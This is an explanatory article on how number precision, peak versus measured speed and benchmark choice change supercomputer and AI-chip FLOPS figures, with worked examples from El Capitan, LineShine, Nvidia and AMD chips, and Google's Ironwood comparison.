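# Supercomputer FLOPS: how number precision and choice of benchmark change the figure

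## What a FLOPS figure measures

Floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS, is the usual unit of speed for supercomputers and for the chips that train AI models. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. One machine can have several correct FLOPS figures that differ greatly.

*Highlights* (2026), a summary from the TOP500 project, lists three FLOPS figures for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993.

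| Benchmark | What the machine has to do | El Capitan's score (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| HPL | Solve a dense system of linear equations in double precision | 1.809 |
| HPL-MxP | Solve a dense system mostly in low precision, then correct the answer to double-precision accuracy | 16.7 |
| HPCG | Solve a sparse system, one whose matrix is mostly zeros, in double precision | 0.0174 |

The highest score is about 960 times the lowest, and all three come from completed runs. Ma (2026), in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, reported that El Capitan still had the same HPL and HPCG scores on the November 2026 list. The HPL-MxP run used a slightly smaller version of the machine, with 11.04 million cores against 11.34 million now. That difference of under 3 percent explains almost none of the gap between the scores, but it does explain why TOP500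 has published two ratios of El Capitan's HPL-MxP score to its HPL score. The ratio is 9.6 with the older HPL score of 1.742 exaflops and 9.2 with the current one.

### FLOP and FLOPS

FLOP without the final S is an amount of work, and FLOPS is a speed. A machine that ran at El Capitan's HPL speed for a day would complete about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because many papers write "FLOPs", with a small s, for the amount.

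FLOPS figures use the standard metric prefixes. A gigaflops is 10^9 operations a second, a teraflops 10^12, a petaflops 10^15, an exaflops 10^18 and a zettaflops 10^21. Single chips now run at tens of teraflops or more, and the five fastest machines on the TOP500 list reach or exceed one exaflops on HPL.

### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit gives the sign. A group of bits called the exponent says which power of two to multiply by, and so how large or small the number is. The remaining bits, the mantissa, hold its digits. For ordinary values the number is

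± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

where the leading 1 takes up no storage because it is always there. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. In that format pi has a positive sign, an exponent of 1 and the mantissa 1001001. The mantissa stands for 73/128, so the stored value is 1.5703125 × 2, or 3.140625. The next larger number that BF16 can hold is 3.15625, and there is nothing in between.

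For a fixed number of bits, a designer has to choose between range and precision. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025) explains that more exponent bits give a larger range, and more mantissa bits give more precision within it. The paper labels short formats by their bit counts, so E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits.

| Format | Bits | Exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Decimal digits | Pi becomes |
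|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 64 | 11 / 52 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 2.2 × 10^-308 | 16 | 3.141592653589793 |
| FP32 (single precision) | 32 | 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 7.2 | 3.1415927 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 / 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.3 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 2.4 | 3.140625 |
| FP16 (half precision) | 16 | 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 3.3 | 3.140625 |
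| FP8, E5M2 | 8 | 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 0.9 | 3 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 8 | 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 1.2 | 3.25 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 4 | 2 / 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |

The number of decimal digits is 0.301 times the number of mantissa bits, counting the hidden 1 as an extra bit. "Normal" values have the hidden 1 in front. Each format can also represent somewhat smaller values with fewer digits. TF32, an Nvidia format, uses 19 bits for arithmetic but takes up 32 in memory.

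Pi makes BF16 look slightly more precise than it is. FP16 has three more mantissa bits but also stores pi as 3.140625, because the next three binary digits of pi happen to be zeros. The difference shows with 2.2, which FP16 stores as about 2.199 and BF16 as about 2.203. BF16 has a wider range. The number 70,000 is too large for FP16, but BF16 stores it as 70,144.

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A shared scale factor for each group of numbers makes such short formats usable. In the "microscaling" formats that Mishra and colleagues used, each block of 32 numbers has its own power-of-two scale factor, which brings the block into the range the format covers.

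INT8 also has 8 bits but no exponent. It holds the whole numbers from -128 to 127, evenly spaced, and a program multiplies them by a separately stored scale factor. With a scale of 1/32, the format covers roughly -4 to 4, and pi becomes 3.15625. That is closer than either kind of FP8 gets, but at the same scale 0.01 becomes zero, whereas E4M3 stores it as about 0.0098. Integer arithmetic is not floating-point arithmetic, so INT8 speeds are properly given in operations per second (OPS), or TOPS for trillions. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) uses these units for LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place from El Capitan in June 2026. It lists the FP64, FP32 and FP16 speeds in FLOPS and the INT8 speed in OPS.

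### Why simulations usually need FP64 and neural networks do not

A physical simulation typically advances in small time steps, each starting from the rounded results of the one before. One LineShine application in Dongarra's report simulated turbulent flow along a wall for 1.5 million steps. A single rounding in FP32 can be off by about 6 parts in 100 million. If each step added one such error, all in the same direction, the total error would be about 9 percent. In FP64 it would be under one part in a billion. Real rounding errors partly cancel, which lowers the total, but each step also involves many roundings and turbulence amplifies small disturbances, both of which can raise it.

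Subtraction can lose accuracy much faster than that. Suppose the air pressure at two neighbouring points is 101,325.12 and 101,325.04 pascals. The difference, which drives the wind, is 0.08 pascals. Near 100,000, FP32 values are about 0.008 apart, so FP32 rounds both pressures and the computed difference is 0.078. The error is more than 2 percent after one subtraction, even though both inputs were accurate to seven digits. FP64 gets the same difference right to about nine digits.

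Parts of a simulation can often run at lower precision, though. The turbulence code stored its data in FP32, which halves the memory traffic, and kept FP64 for the calculations on its critical path.

Training a neural network can tolerate some rounding error, partly because no single set of weights is the correct answer. The training program uses a small sample of the data to estimate which way to adjust each weight, then repeats this many thousands of times with fresh samples. These estimates are already noisy, so modest rounding errors add little, and later steps can correct for them.

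Mishra and colleagues at Nvidia trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), once in BF16 and once with FP8 inputs to most of the large matrix multiplications. Throughout training, the two versions differed by less than half a percent in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning also matched. The program simulated FP8 arithmetic by rounding BF16 numbers to FP8 and back before each multiplication, so the experiment is a fair test of accuracy but gives no direct evidence on speed.

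The same experiments also show that the tolerance has limits. Parts of the attention calculation, along with the model's input and output layers, stayed in higher precision. The gradients, the values used to adjust the weights, also needed the more precise of the two FP8 formats in the larger model. With E5M2, which has one fewer mantissa bit than E4M3, a model with 843 million parameters trained about as well, but the lost bit made the 8-billion-parameter model substantially worse. Most of the arithmetic in a training run can therefore use low precision, but only where someone has worked out which parts can tolerate it.

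### Peak and measured performance

A FLOPS figure also depends on whether it was calculated from the hardware's specifications or measured in a run. Peak performance is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle, and it can be calculated by multiplying figures from a data sheet. Measured performance is the number of operations credited to a completed run, divided by the time the run took. The TOP500 list gives peak performance as Rpeak and measured performance on the HPL benchmark as Rmax.

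LineShine makes a convenient example of a peak, because the whole calculation fits in four steps and uses only one type of chip.

1. *Operations per core per cycle.* Each core of the machine's LX2 processor has a matrix unit, circuitry that multiplies small blocks of numbers at once. It works on vectors of 512 bits, which hold eight FP64 numbers each. Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in another gives 64 products, and the unit adds each product to a running total. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so the core does 128 per cycle.
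2. *One chip.* The LX2 has 304 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles a second. 304 × 1.55 billion × 128 = 60.3 trillion operations a second, or 60.3 teraflops.
3. *Number of chips.* TOP500 lists 13,789,440 cores for the whole machine. Divided by 304, that is 45,360 chips. The count agrees with *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulator that runs on LineShine, which describes 22,680 nodes with two processors in each.
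4. *The machine.* 45,360 × 60.3136 teraflops = 2,735.82 petaflops, or 2.736 exaflops.

The result matches the listed peak to the last digit. However, Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, got the figure of 128 by working backwards from the advertised 60.3 teraflops, and found that it fitted a 512-bit design. The match shows how the listed peak was calculated, but not that the machine can run at that speed.

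Even this simple product depends on which cores are counted and which clock rate is used. Each cluster on the chip contains 40 cores, but two are switched off, and the peak counts only the 38 active cores (Cozma, 2026, *TOP500 at ISC'26*). TOP500 (2026) calculates peaks from the advertised clock rate and warns that processors with a faster "turbo" mode may run above it, which would make the ratio of measured to peak speed look better than it should.

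On HPL, LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, about 80 percent of its peak. El Capitan reached 1.809 exaflops, 64 percent of its 2.821-exaflop peak. El Capitan therefore has a higher peak than LineShine despite its lower score, and would rank first by peak. TOP500 reported no change in the ten leading systems in November 2026, so the two rankings still differ.

No real program keeps every unit busy, mainly because the chip has to wait for numbers to arrive from memory. The fast memory on an LX2 delivers about 4 terabytes a second, or half a trillion FP64 numbers. To run at 60.3 teraflops, the chip would have to use each number it fetches in about 120 operations. Calculations on large dense matrices allow that much reuse, unlike many other problems.

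### What to ask of any figure

Two FLOPS figures are comparable only if the answers to these questions are the same for both, or if someone has converted one figure to the same basis as the other.

- *Which precision?* Dongarra gives LineShine a peak of 2.7 exaflops in FP64, 5.4 in FP32 and about 11 in FP16. The chips are the same in each case, and they do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. A figure with no format attached could be any of these.

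- *Peak or measured?* A company can announce a peak before it has plugged in a single chip. Where the source does not say, a product of chip count and data-sheet speed is a peak.

- *Which problem, and on how much of the machine?* A high score on dense equations says little about other work. Dongarra reports that CerebroSim, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, ran at 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. The FP64 peak of those nodes is about 2,220 petaflops, so the simulation ran at roughly 1.1 percent of it. That is no sign of a bad program. LineShine leads the world on HPCG with 22 petaflops, which is 0.8 percent of its peak.

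- *Which operations were credited?* The count in a measured result is seldom a tally of what the chips did. HPL-MxP credits a run with the operations of the standard method for solving the equations, a number fixed by the size of the problem, and leaves out the extra work of correcting the answer. Some advertised peaks for AI chips go further and include multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. El Capitan's 16.7 exaflops is therefore a measured speed, but it is not a count of double-precision operations, and putting it beside another machine's FP64 peak would compare two different things.

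## Why one chip has a different peak for each number format

Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip that entered full production in 2026, has a peak of 33 teraflops in FP64 and 35,000 in FP4. An FP64 number is 16 times as long as an FP4 number, but the FP4 peak is more than 1,000 times the FP64 peak. Part of the gap exists because short numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less wiring and energy to move. The rest comes from Nvidia's decision to give most of the chip's arithmetic circuitry to the short formats that AI uses.

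### Why shorter numbers are faster

A binary multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other, then adds up the results. An FP64 mantissa has 53 bits, counting the hidden 1, so the circuit forms 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products. The circuit's area grows roughly in proportion to that count, and so to the square of the mantissa length.

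| Format | Mantissa bits, with the hidden 1 | One-bit products | Multipliers in the space of one FP64 multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 | 1 |
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 5 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 23 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 44 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 16 | 176 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 702 |

The last column overstates the gain because a working unit also has to add the exponents, align the products and sum them. The circuits for these steps shrink more slowly than the multiplier, so with very short numbers they take up most of the space.

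Every multiplier also needs a supply of numbers. A bundle of 512 wires can deliver 8 FP64 numbers, 32 FP16 numbers or 64 FP8 numbers per cycle, so halving the length of the numbers doubles the supply without any new wiring. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, follows this pattern, with peaks of 495 teraflops in TF32 (which takes up 32 bits in memory), 989 in 16-bit formats and 1,979 in FP8. FP16 and BF16 have the same peak on the H100 because a number in either format takes up 16 wires, even though a BF16 multiplier could be about half the size.

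Halving the length of each number also halves memory traffic. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, which is about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers or 3.35 trillion 8-bit numbers. A program limited by memory speed can therefore run up to twice as fast when its numbers are half as long. The H100 also has to stay within 700 watts, and shorter numbers use less energy because the chip switches fewer wires to process them.

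### What a matrix unit does in one cycle

*Overview of New Floating-Point Standards* (Mikaitis, 2025) describes the basic step of a matrix unit as D = C + A × B, where each letter stands for a small block of numbers. The block size varies from chip to chip. With 4 × 4 blocks, each of the 16 entries in D needs four multiplications and four additions, so the step takes 128 operations. A and B together hold only 32 numbers, and the unit uses each one four times. Done separately, the 64 multiplications would need 128 inputs. Doubling the width and height of the blocks multiplies the operations by eight but the inputs only by four, so larger units need less wiring per operation.

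AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, shows how much the rate can depend on the format. AMD lists 256 "work group processors" with a top clock speed of 2.4 billion cycles a second. Dividing the chip's peaks by those two numbers gives the number of operations each processor can do per cycle: 65,536 in FP4, 32,768 in FP8, 8,192 in FP16, 512 in FP32 and about 8 in FP64.

Matrix units often multiply in a short format but keep the running total, or accumulator, in FP32. Suppose a program adds up 4,096 ones. In BF16 the total sticks at 256, because the next number BF16 can hold is 258, and 256 + 1 rounds down to 256. In FP16 the total sticks at 2,048. In FP32 the total reaches 4,096, and would not stick until about 16.8 million. An entry in a large matrix product can be the sum of several thousand terms, so a short accumulator would lose many of them.

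The multiplications do not need FP32, since the product of two 4-bit mantissas has at most 8 bits, which FP32 can hold exactly. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026) calculate in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* that adding *k* products with the same scale needs up to log₂ *k* extra bits. The sum of 4,096 products of E4M3 numbers therefore needs up to 8 + 12 = 20 bits, which fits in FP32's 24-bit mantissa. FP16 products take up 22 bits each, so rounding can begin after four of them.

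The longer total also adds little data traffic, because it can stay close to the matrix unit while the unit processes thousands of short inputs. As Mikaitis explains, the hardware can also add several products before it normalizes and rounds the result, which saves chip area and time.

### The peaks of eight chips

Chip makers publish peaks on different bases, so the figures need converting before comparison. Nvidia lists 72 petaflops of FP8 for a board of eight B200 chips, but that figure relies on structured sparsity, a feature that skips zeros. Without sparsity, the board's peak is 36 petaflops, or 4.5 per chip. Nvidia's starred H100 figures also assume sparsity and need halving. *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (The Next Platform, 2025) gives a peak of 42.52 exaflops of FP8 for a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips, or 4.6 petaflops per chip.

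The table gives peaks in teraflops, all without sparsity. A dash means that the maker lists no speed for that format.

| Chip | FP64 | FP16 / BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | 16-bit peak divided by FP64 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 61 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 121 |
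| AMD MI300A | 123 | 981 | 1,961 | – | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 2,517 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 32 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5,030 | 20,100 | 40,300 | about 1,000 |
| Google Ironwood | – | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | – |

The B200 and B300 rows are for the eight-chip boards. Nvidia also sells slightly faster versions in which the chips share a module with an ordinary processor. In those versions, each B200 reaches 40 teraflops of FP64 and 10,000 of FP4 (Nvidia lists figures for a pair, which are twice as high). For a rack of 72 B300s, Nvidia lists 100 teraflops of FP64, or about 1.4 per chip.

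The Rubin figures come from a June 2026 data sheet in which Nvidia calls them preliminary. By October, Nvidia had lowered the chip's memory speed from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second but had not changed the arithmetic peaks shown in the table. A program limited by memory speed would run about 13 percent slower.

Even within FP64, a chip can have two peaks, one for its matrix units and one for its vector units, which handle ordinary element-by-element arithmetic. The H100 reaches 67 teraflops with its matrix units and 34 with its vector units. For the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, the figures are 123 and 61. El Capitan's listed peak is about 63 teraflops for each of its roughly 45,000 chips, so it appears to use the vector rate plus a small contribution from the ordinary processor cores. Using the matrix rate would nearly double the machine's peak and roughly halve its HPL efficiency.

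The ratios between the shorter formats' peaks also vary by chip, so bit counts alone are not enough to calculate one peak from another. On the B200, the peak doubles each time the format's length halves, from 16 bits to 8 to 4. Nvidia notes that the B300's FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak, and Rubin's FP8 peak is 4.4 times its 16-bit peak. FP6, a six-bit format, runs at the FP8 rate on Nvidia's chips and the MI455X but at the FP4 rate on the MI355X.

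### The decline of native FP64

None of Nvidia's three later chips matches the H100's 67 teraflops of FP64. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, pointed out the drop from the H100's generation to the B200's. The fall from the B200 to the B300 is far steeper. Eight B200s have 296 teraflops of FP64 and eight B300s have 10, about 30 times less. (Dividing the rounded figures of 37 and 1.2 teraflops per chip gives 31.)

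The B300 and B200 each have 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, according to Nvidia, and their FP8 and 16-bit peaks are the same. The B300's FP4 peak is 50% higher. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* describes this as a trade-off against FP64 and INT8 performance. The INT8 peak fell by about the same proportion as the FP64 peak, from 4,500 trillion operations a second to about 150, according to Uchino and colleagues.

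Such a low FP64 rate slows even programs that need little arithmetic. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, gives the example of a simulation that updates each point of a grid from its own value and those of its six neighbours. It does only about half an operation for every byte it reads. The B300's memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, enough to support 4 teraflops of this work, but its FP64 circuits can do only about 1.3, so the simulation would run at about a third of the speed that the memory allows. Rubin avoids this problem because its FP64 circuits can do 33 teraflops, while its memory could support only 10 or 11 for the same work. Rubin's FP64 peak is therefore enough for many simulations, even though it is no higher than the H100's vector rate.

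For dense matrix work in FP64, Nvidia now also lists a Rubin peak of 200 teraflops that software assembles from low-precision operations.

AMD's matrix FP64 peak fell from 123 teraflops on the MI300A to 78.6 on the MI355X and 5 on the MI455X. Between the MI355X and the MI455X, AMD quadrupled the FP4 and FP8 peaks and doubled most of the others, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*.

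The decline comes from demand, not a physical limit. AMD plans a sister chip to the MI455X, the MI430X, with the same general design and amount of memory. It has 288 teraflops of FP64 in hardware, more than four times the H100's figure, and Jon Peddie Research expects it in the first half of 2027 (*AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*). TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* attributes the split to AI data centres prioritising fast FP4 and FP8 for most of their work. LineShine's processor is another exception, with an FP16 peak only four times its FP64 peak, which is the ratio expected from the length of the numbers alone.

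### Growth from the H100 to Rubin

How fast Nvidia's chips have improved since the H100 depends almost entirely on the number format. The figures below are in teraflops without sparsity, except for INT8, which is in trillions of integer operations per second.

| Format | H100 | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, best native rate | 67 | 33 | fell by half |
| FP64, vector units only | 34 | 33 | almost none |
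| FP16 / BF16 | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 times |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 times |
| FP4 | none | 35,000 | 17.7 times the H100's FP8 peak |
| INT8 | 1,979 | 250 | fell to about an eighth |

The 4-bit row has no true growth rate because the H100 has no FP4 circuits. Rubin's FP4 peak is 17.7 times the H100's FP8 peak, but half of that increase comes from using shorter numbers. The B200 and Rubin both have FP4 circuits, and Rubin's FP4 peak is 3.9 times the B200's.

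Some of the growth also comes from more silicon. The H100 is a single piece with 80 billion transistors, and the B200 has 2.6 times as many. The B200's 16-bit and FP8 peaks are only about 2.3 times as high, so the speed per transistor in those formats fell slightly.

Power has risen as well. In a comparison of scientific workloads, Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts for each Rubin chip and 700 for each H100-generation chip. At those wattages, peak performance per watt rose by a factor of about 1.6 for 16-bit formats and about 3.4 for FP8, but fell to about a fifth for native FP64.

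### Structured sparsity

Structured sparsity requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights in a neural network to be zero. For example, if the weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and -0.4 and the inputs are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, two of the four products are zero and the sum is 0.9*a* - 0.4*d*. The chip stores only the two nonzero weights, with a short code for their positions. It uses the code to pick out *a* and *d*, and finishes in half the time.

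Nvidia counts all four multiplications in its advertised peak, which doubles the figure. It introduced the H100's version of the feature as doubling the performance of standard matrix operations. The H100's FP8 peak is therefore 3,958 teraflops with sparsity and 1,979 without. Only networks whose weights fit the pattern get the speed-up.

To make a network fit the pattern, developers usually delete the two smallest weights in each group of four, then train the network further to recover the lost accuracy. Using the feature throughout training is harder because the best pattern changes as the weights change. The backward pass also uses the same weights with rows and columns swapped, which can break up the groups of four.

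There is limited evidence on how often anyone uses the feature. In *An Investigation of FP8 Across Accelerators for LLM Inference*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote that ordinary dense multiplication remained dominant for language models because pruning reduced accuracy and gave limited speed-ups. They cited two attempts at pruning but did not survey the models that companies run.

Nvidia's product decisions also suggest that most customers don't rely on sparsity, at least for training. The B300 has a dense FP4 peak 50% higher than the B200's, but the same sparse peak. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 35 petaflops of FP4 for training, which is dense, and 50 for inference (running a finished model), which it labels sparse. It expects some inference to use the higher rate, since it assumes sparse FP4 in its projections for running a large language model on Rubin.

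The dense figure is no longer always half the sparse one. The faster version of the B300 has 20 petaflops of sparse FP4 and 15 of dense, so the sparse figure is only a third higher. Rubin's higher figure of 50 petaflops is 43 percent above its lower figure of 35, and Nvidia attributes the higher one to "adaptive compression" in hardware.

Comparisons that mix sparse and dense peaks are easy to find. A chart in the Rubin data sheet shows Rubin with ten times the B200's output per megawatt, but it uses sparse FP4 for Rubin and dense FP4 for the B200. Those peaks differ by a factor of 5.6, while the dense peaks differ by a factor of only 3.9. Tom's Hardware listed FP8 figures of 4.5 petaflops for the B200 and 10 for the B300. The first is dense and the second sparse, so the speed seems to more than double when it is actually unchanged. Early versions of Matsuoka's paper apparently mixed up number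 formats, giving Rubin's 16-bit rate of about 4 petaflops as its dense FP8 rate. The correction raised the figure by a factor of 4.4.

### Why one chip's FP8 or FP4 may not match another's

Two chips with the same FP8 peak can give answers of different quality, partly because the name "FP8" does not fully specify the format. Intel's Gaudi 2, an AI chip that Kim and colleagues compared with Nvidia's H100, reserves more bit patterns for special values such as infinity in the E4M3 version of FP8. Its largest E4M3 number is therefore 240, compared with 448 on the H100.

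Scaling makes a larger difference in practice. A program can fix one scale factor in advance for a whole matrix, which is fast, or calculate a new one for each row as the data arrives, which is more accurate. Kim and colleagues present results for both methods on the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With factors fixed in advance, its score on a set of arithmetic word problems fell from 75.7 percent in BF16 to 70.4 percent in FP8. With factors calculated for each row, it rose from 83.1 to 84.5 percent. The two tests used different setups, so the scores can be compared only within each pair. Both FP8 versions would count equally towards a chip's FP8 speed.

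Scale factors matter even more in FP4, and AMD and Nvidia use different ones. AMD's headline FP4 figures are for MXFP4, the microscaling version, which has one power-of-two scale for every 32 numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one FP8 scale for every 16 numbers, plus one FP32 scale for the whole matrix.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 7. With MXFP4's power-of-two scale, the nearest values FP4 can reach are 6 and 8, so the error is 14 percent either way. NVFP4's FP8 scale can be 1.125, and 6 × 1.125 is 6.75, an error of less than 4 percent. The finer scales take up slightly more memory, so NVFP4 averages 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 4.25. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* sensibly lists the two formats on separate rows, with 40.26 petaflops of MXFP4 for the MI455X and 35 petaflops of NVFP4 for Rubin. AMD's figure is 15 percent higher, but it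 is for the coarser format.

The accumulator can also differ. Mikaitis lists FP32 as the accumulation format for FP8 inputs in both Nvidia's and AMD's instruction sets, but Kim and colleagues report that the H100 keeps only 14 bits when it multiplies FP8 matrices, while the Gaudi chips always accumulate in full FP32. Programmers can recover some of the lost accuracy by regularly moving the H100's partial sums to its ordinary FP32 circuits. This complicates the program, and the FP8 peak does not account for the time the extra additions take.

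The specification for the MX formats lets each maker choose the internal precision and the order of the additions. Mikaitis and his collaborators tested two successive generations of Nvidia chips and found that their accumulators differed by one bit and that neither rounded to the nearest value. The same program can therefore give slightly different results on two chips even when both use the same format, scale factors and inputs.

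## Announced exaflops compared on a common basis

Most exaflops figures that AI companies announce are calculated peaks in short number formats, while TOP500 scores are measured speeds in FP64. Companies and journalists often compare the two directly, and in the best-known case this inflated an AI cluster's advantage by a factor of about 50.

### Google's Ironwood pod and El Capitan

In April 2025 Google introduced Ironwood, the seventh generation of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that it rents out through its cloud service. Google's announcement, *Ironwood* (2025), lists a pod of 9,216 chips at 42.5 exaflops in total. Google described this as more than 24 times the compute power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with 1.7 exaflops.

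The 42.5 exaflops is an FP8 peak. Each of the 9,216 chips has a peak of 4,614 teraflops, for a total of 42.52 exaflops. The 1.7 exaflops is El Capitan's HPL score at the time, which DatacenterDynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* (2025) gave more exactly as 1.742. Google must have used the unrounded score, since dividing 42.5 by 1.742 gives 24.4, while dividing by 1.7 gives 25.

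A like-for-like comparison requires El Capitan's FP8 peak. AMD (2025) lists 1,961.2 teraflops of FP8 without sparsity for each of El Capitan's MI300A chips, and 980.6 teraflops for 16-bit formats. The number of chips is less certain. Each MI300A has 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU compute units, and TOP500 appears to count all 252 as cores. On that basis, the 11.04 million cores behind the older HPL score correspond to about 43,800 chips, and the 11.34 million cores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) correspond to 45,000. ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* used 43,808. Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform, whose critique appears in TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster* (2025), used 44,544.

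| Machine and chip count | FP8 peak (exaflops) | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Compared with the pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood pod, 9,216 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 1 |
| El Capitan, 43,808 | 85.9 | 43.0 | 2.02 times |
| El Capitan, 44,544 | 87.4 | 43.7 | 2.05 times |
| El Capitan, 45,000 | 88.3 | 44.1 | 2.08 times |

El Capitan is about twice as fast as the pod in both FP8 and 16-bit formats, whichever count is right. The ratio is the same because both chips run FP8 at twice their 16-bit rate.

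Nearly all of the error in Google's ratio comes from precision. El Capitan's 43,808 chips have a combined FP8 peak 49 times the HPL score that Google used. That FP8 peak is 31 times the machine's FP64 peak, listed at the time as 2.746 exaflops, and the FP64 peak is about 1.6 times the measured HPL score.

Scaling by the number of bits would not have fixed the comparison. ITdaily multiplied El Capitan's 1.7 exaflops by eight, because an FP64 number is eight times as long as an FP8 number, and got 13.6 exaflops, which would still leave the pod ahead by a factor of three. The MI300A's FP8 peak is 32 times its FP64 vector peak, so multiplying by eight understates the ratio by a factor of four, even before accounting for the gap between peak and measured speed.

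Buntz (2025), in *Hold your exaflops! Why comparing AI clusters to supercomputers is bananas*, found a similar mismatch when he multiplied 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. FP16 ran about 15 times faster than FP64, although its numbers are only a quarter as long, and FP32 ran slightly slower than FP64. When he added up millions of numbers in FP16, the program returned an error value instead of a total, perhaps because the sum had exceeded FP16's maximum of 65,504.

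The comparison cannot be made in FP64 because Google lists no FP64 speed for Ironwood. ITdaily expected the chip to do badly on HPL.

Prickett Morgan called Google's version "a perfectly silly comparison" and then compared costs. Google does not sell pods, so he estimated that one costs $445 million to build, or $21 per teraflops of 16-bit peak. He put the cost of renting one for three years at $1.1 billion, or $52 per teraflops. El Capitan cost $600 million, or $14 per teraflops. He also notes that nobody gets better deals on such hardware than the US Department of Energy, so El Capitan's price is a poor guide to what anyone else would pay.

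Some press coverage made the claim more misleading. VentureBeat's headline, *Google’s new Ironwood chip is 24x more powerful* (2025), attributed the pod's claimed advantage to a single chip. One chip peaks at 4.6 petaflops, so El Capitan's HPL score is about 380 times higher even without adjusting for precision.

### What can be said for Google's comparison

Google did disclose the format, FP8, but only in the chart captions and not in the sentence that makes the comparison. For a customer who wants to train or run language models, the FP8 peak is more relevant than an FP64 score. Prickett Morgan himself accepts that comparing AI systems with scientific supercomputers is reasonable in principle.

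Each Ironwood chip has 2.35 times the FP8 peak of an MI300A. El Capitan has the higher total only because it has almost five times as many chips.

The pod probably also delivers more FP8 compute per megawatt than El Capitan. Google rates the pod at nearly 10 megawatts, or about 4.3 exaflops per megawatt. AMD rates the MI300A at a maximum of 550 watts, or 760 with liquid cooling, so El Capitan's 43,808 units could draw between 24 and 33 megawatts, giving 2.6 to 3.6 exaflops per megawatt. All of these power figures are based on ratings rather than measurements. The El Capitan estimate also excludes its network and cooling, and including them would widen the pod's lead.

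El Capitan has 3.4 times the Ironwood pod's total memory speed, a larger lead than it has in arithmetic. This matters because Google presented Ironwood as a chip for inference, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained language model. The pod's memory delivers 68 petabytes a second in total (7.37 terabytes per chip), and El Capitan's delivers about 232 (5.3 per chip). Google could have defended the claim that Ironwood is more than twice as fast per chip as the world's fastest supercomputer in the number format its customers use.

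Google revised the announcement on 23 April 2025, two weeks after publishing it, but kept the comparison, which was still there in July 2026. It seems to have corrected another mistake, in Ironwood's memory speed. TechPowerUp (2025), reporting on the original version, gave the speed as 7.2 terabits a second. The revised post gives 7.37 terabytes a second, about eight times as much.

Google was more careful in its later technical material. In slides for Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, Google (2025) labelled the 4,614 teraflops as FP8 and compared Ironwood with TPU v5p, an earlier Google chip. Google Cloud also compared Ironwood with older TPUs when it announced that customers would soon be able to rent it.

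### Colossus in double precision

The opposite conversion makes an AI cluster look surprisingly good at scientific arithmetic. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis initially had 100,000 H100s. *Colossus versus El Capitan* assumes at least 60 teraflops of FP64 per chip, which gives Colossus a peak of 6 exaflops. Nvidia's data-sheet figure of 67 teraflops would make it 6.7. El Capitan, then the top-ranked machine, had a listed peak of 2.746 exaflops, so Colossus appears to have more than twice its FP64 speed.

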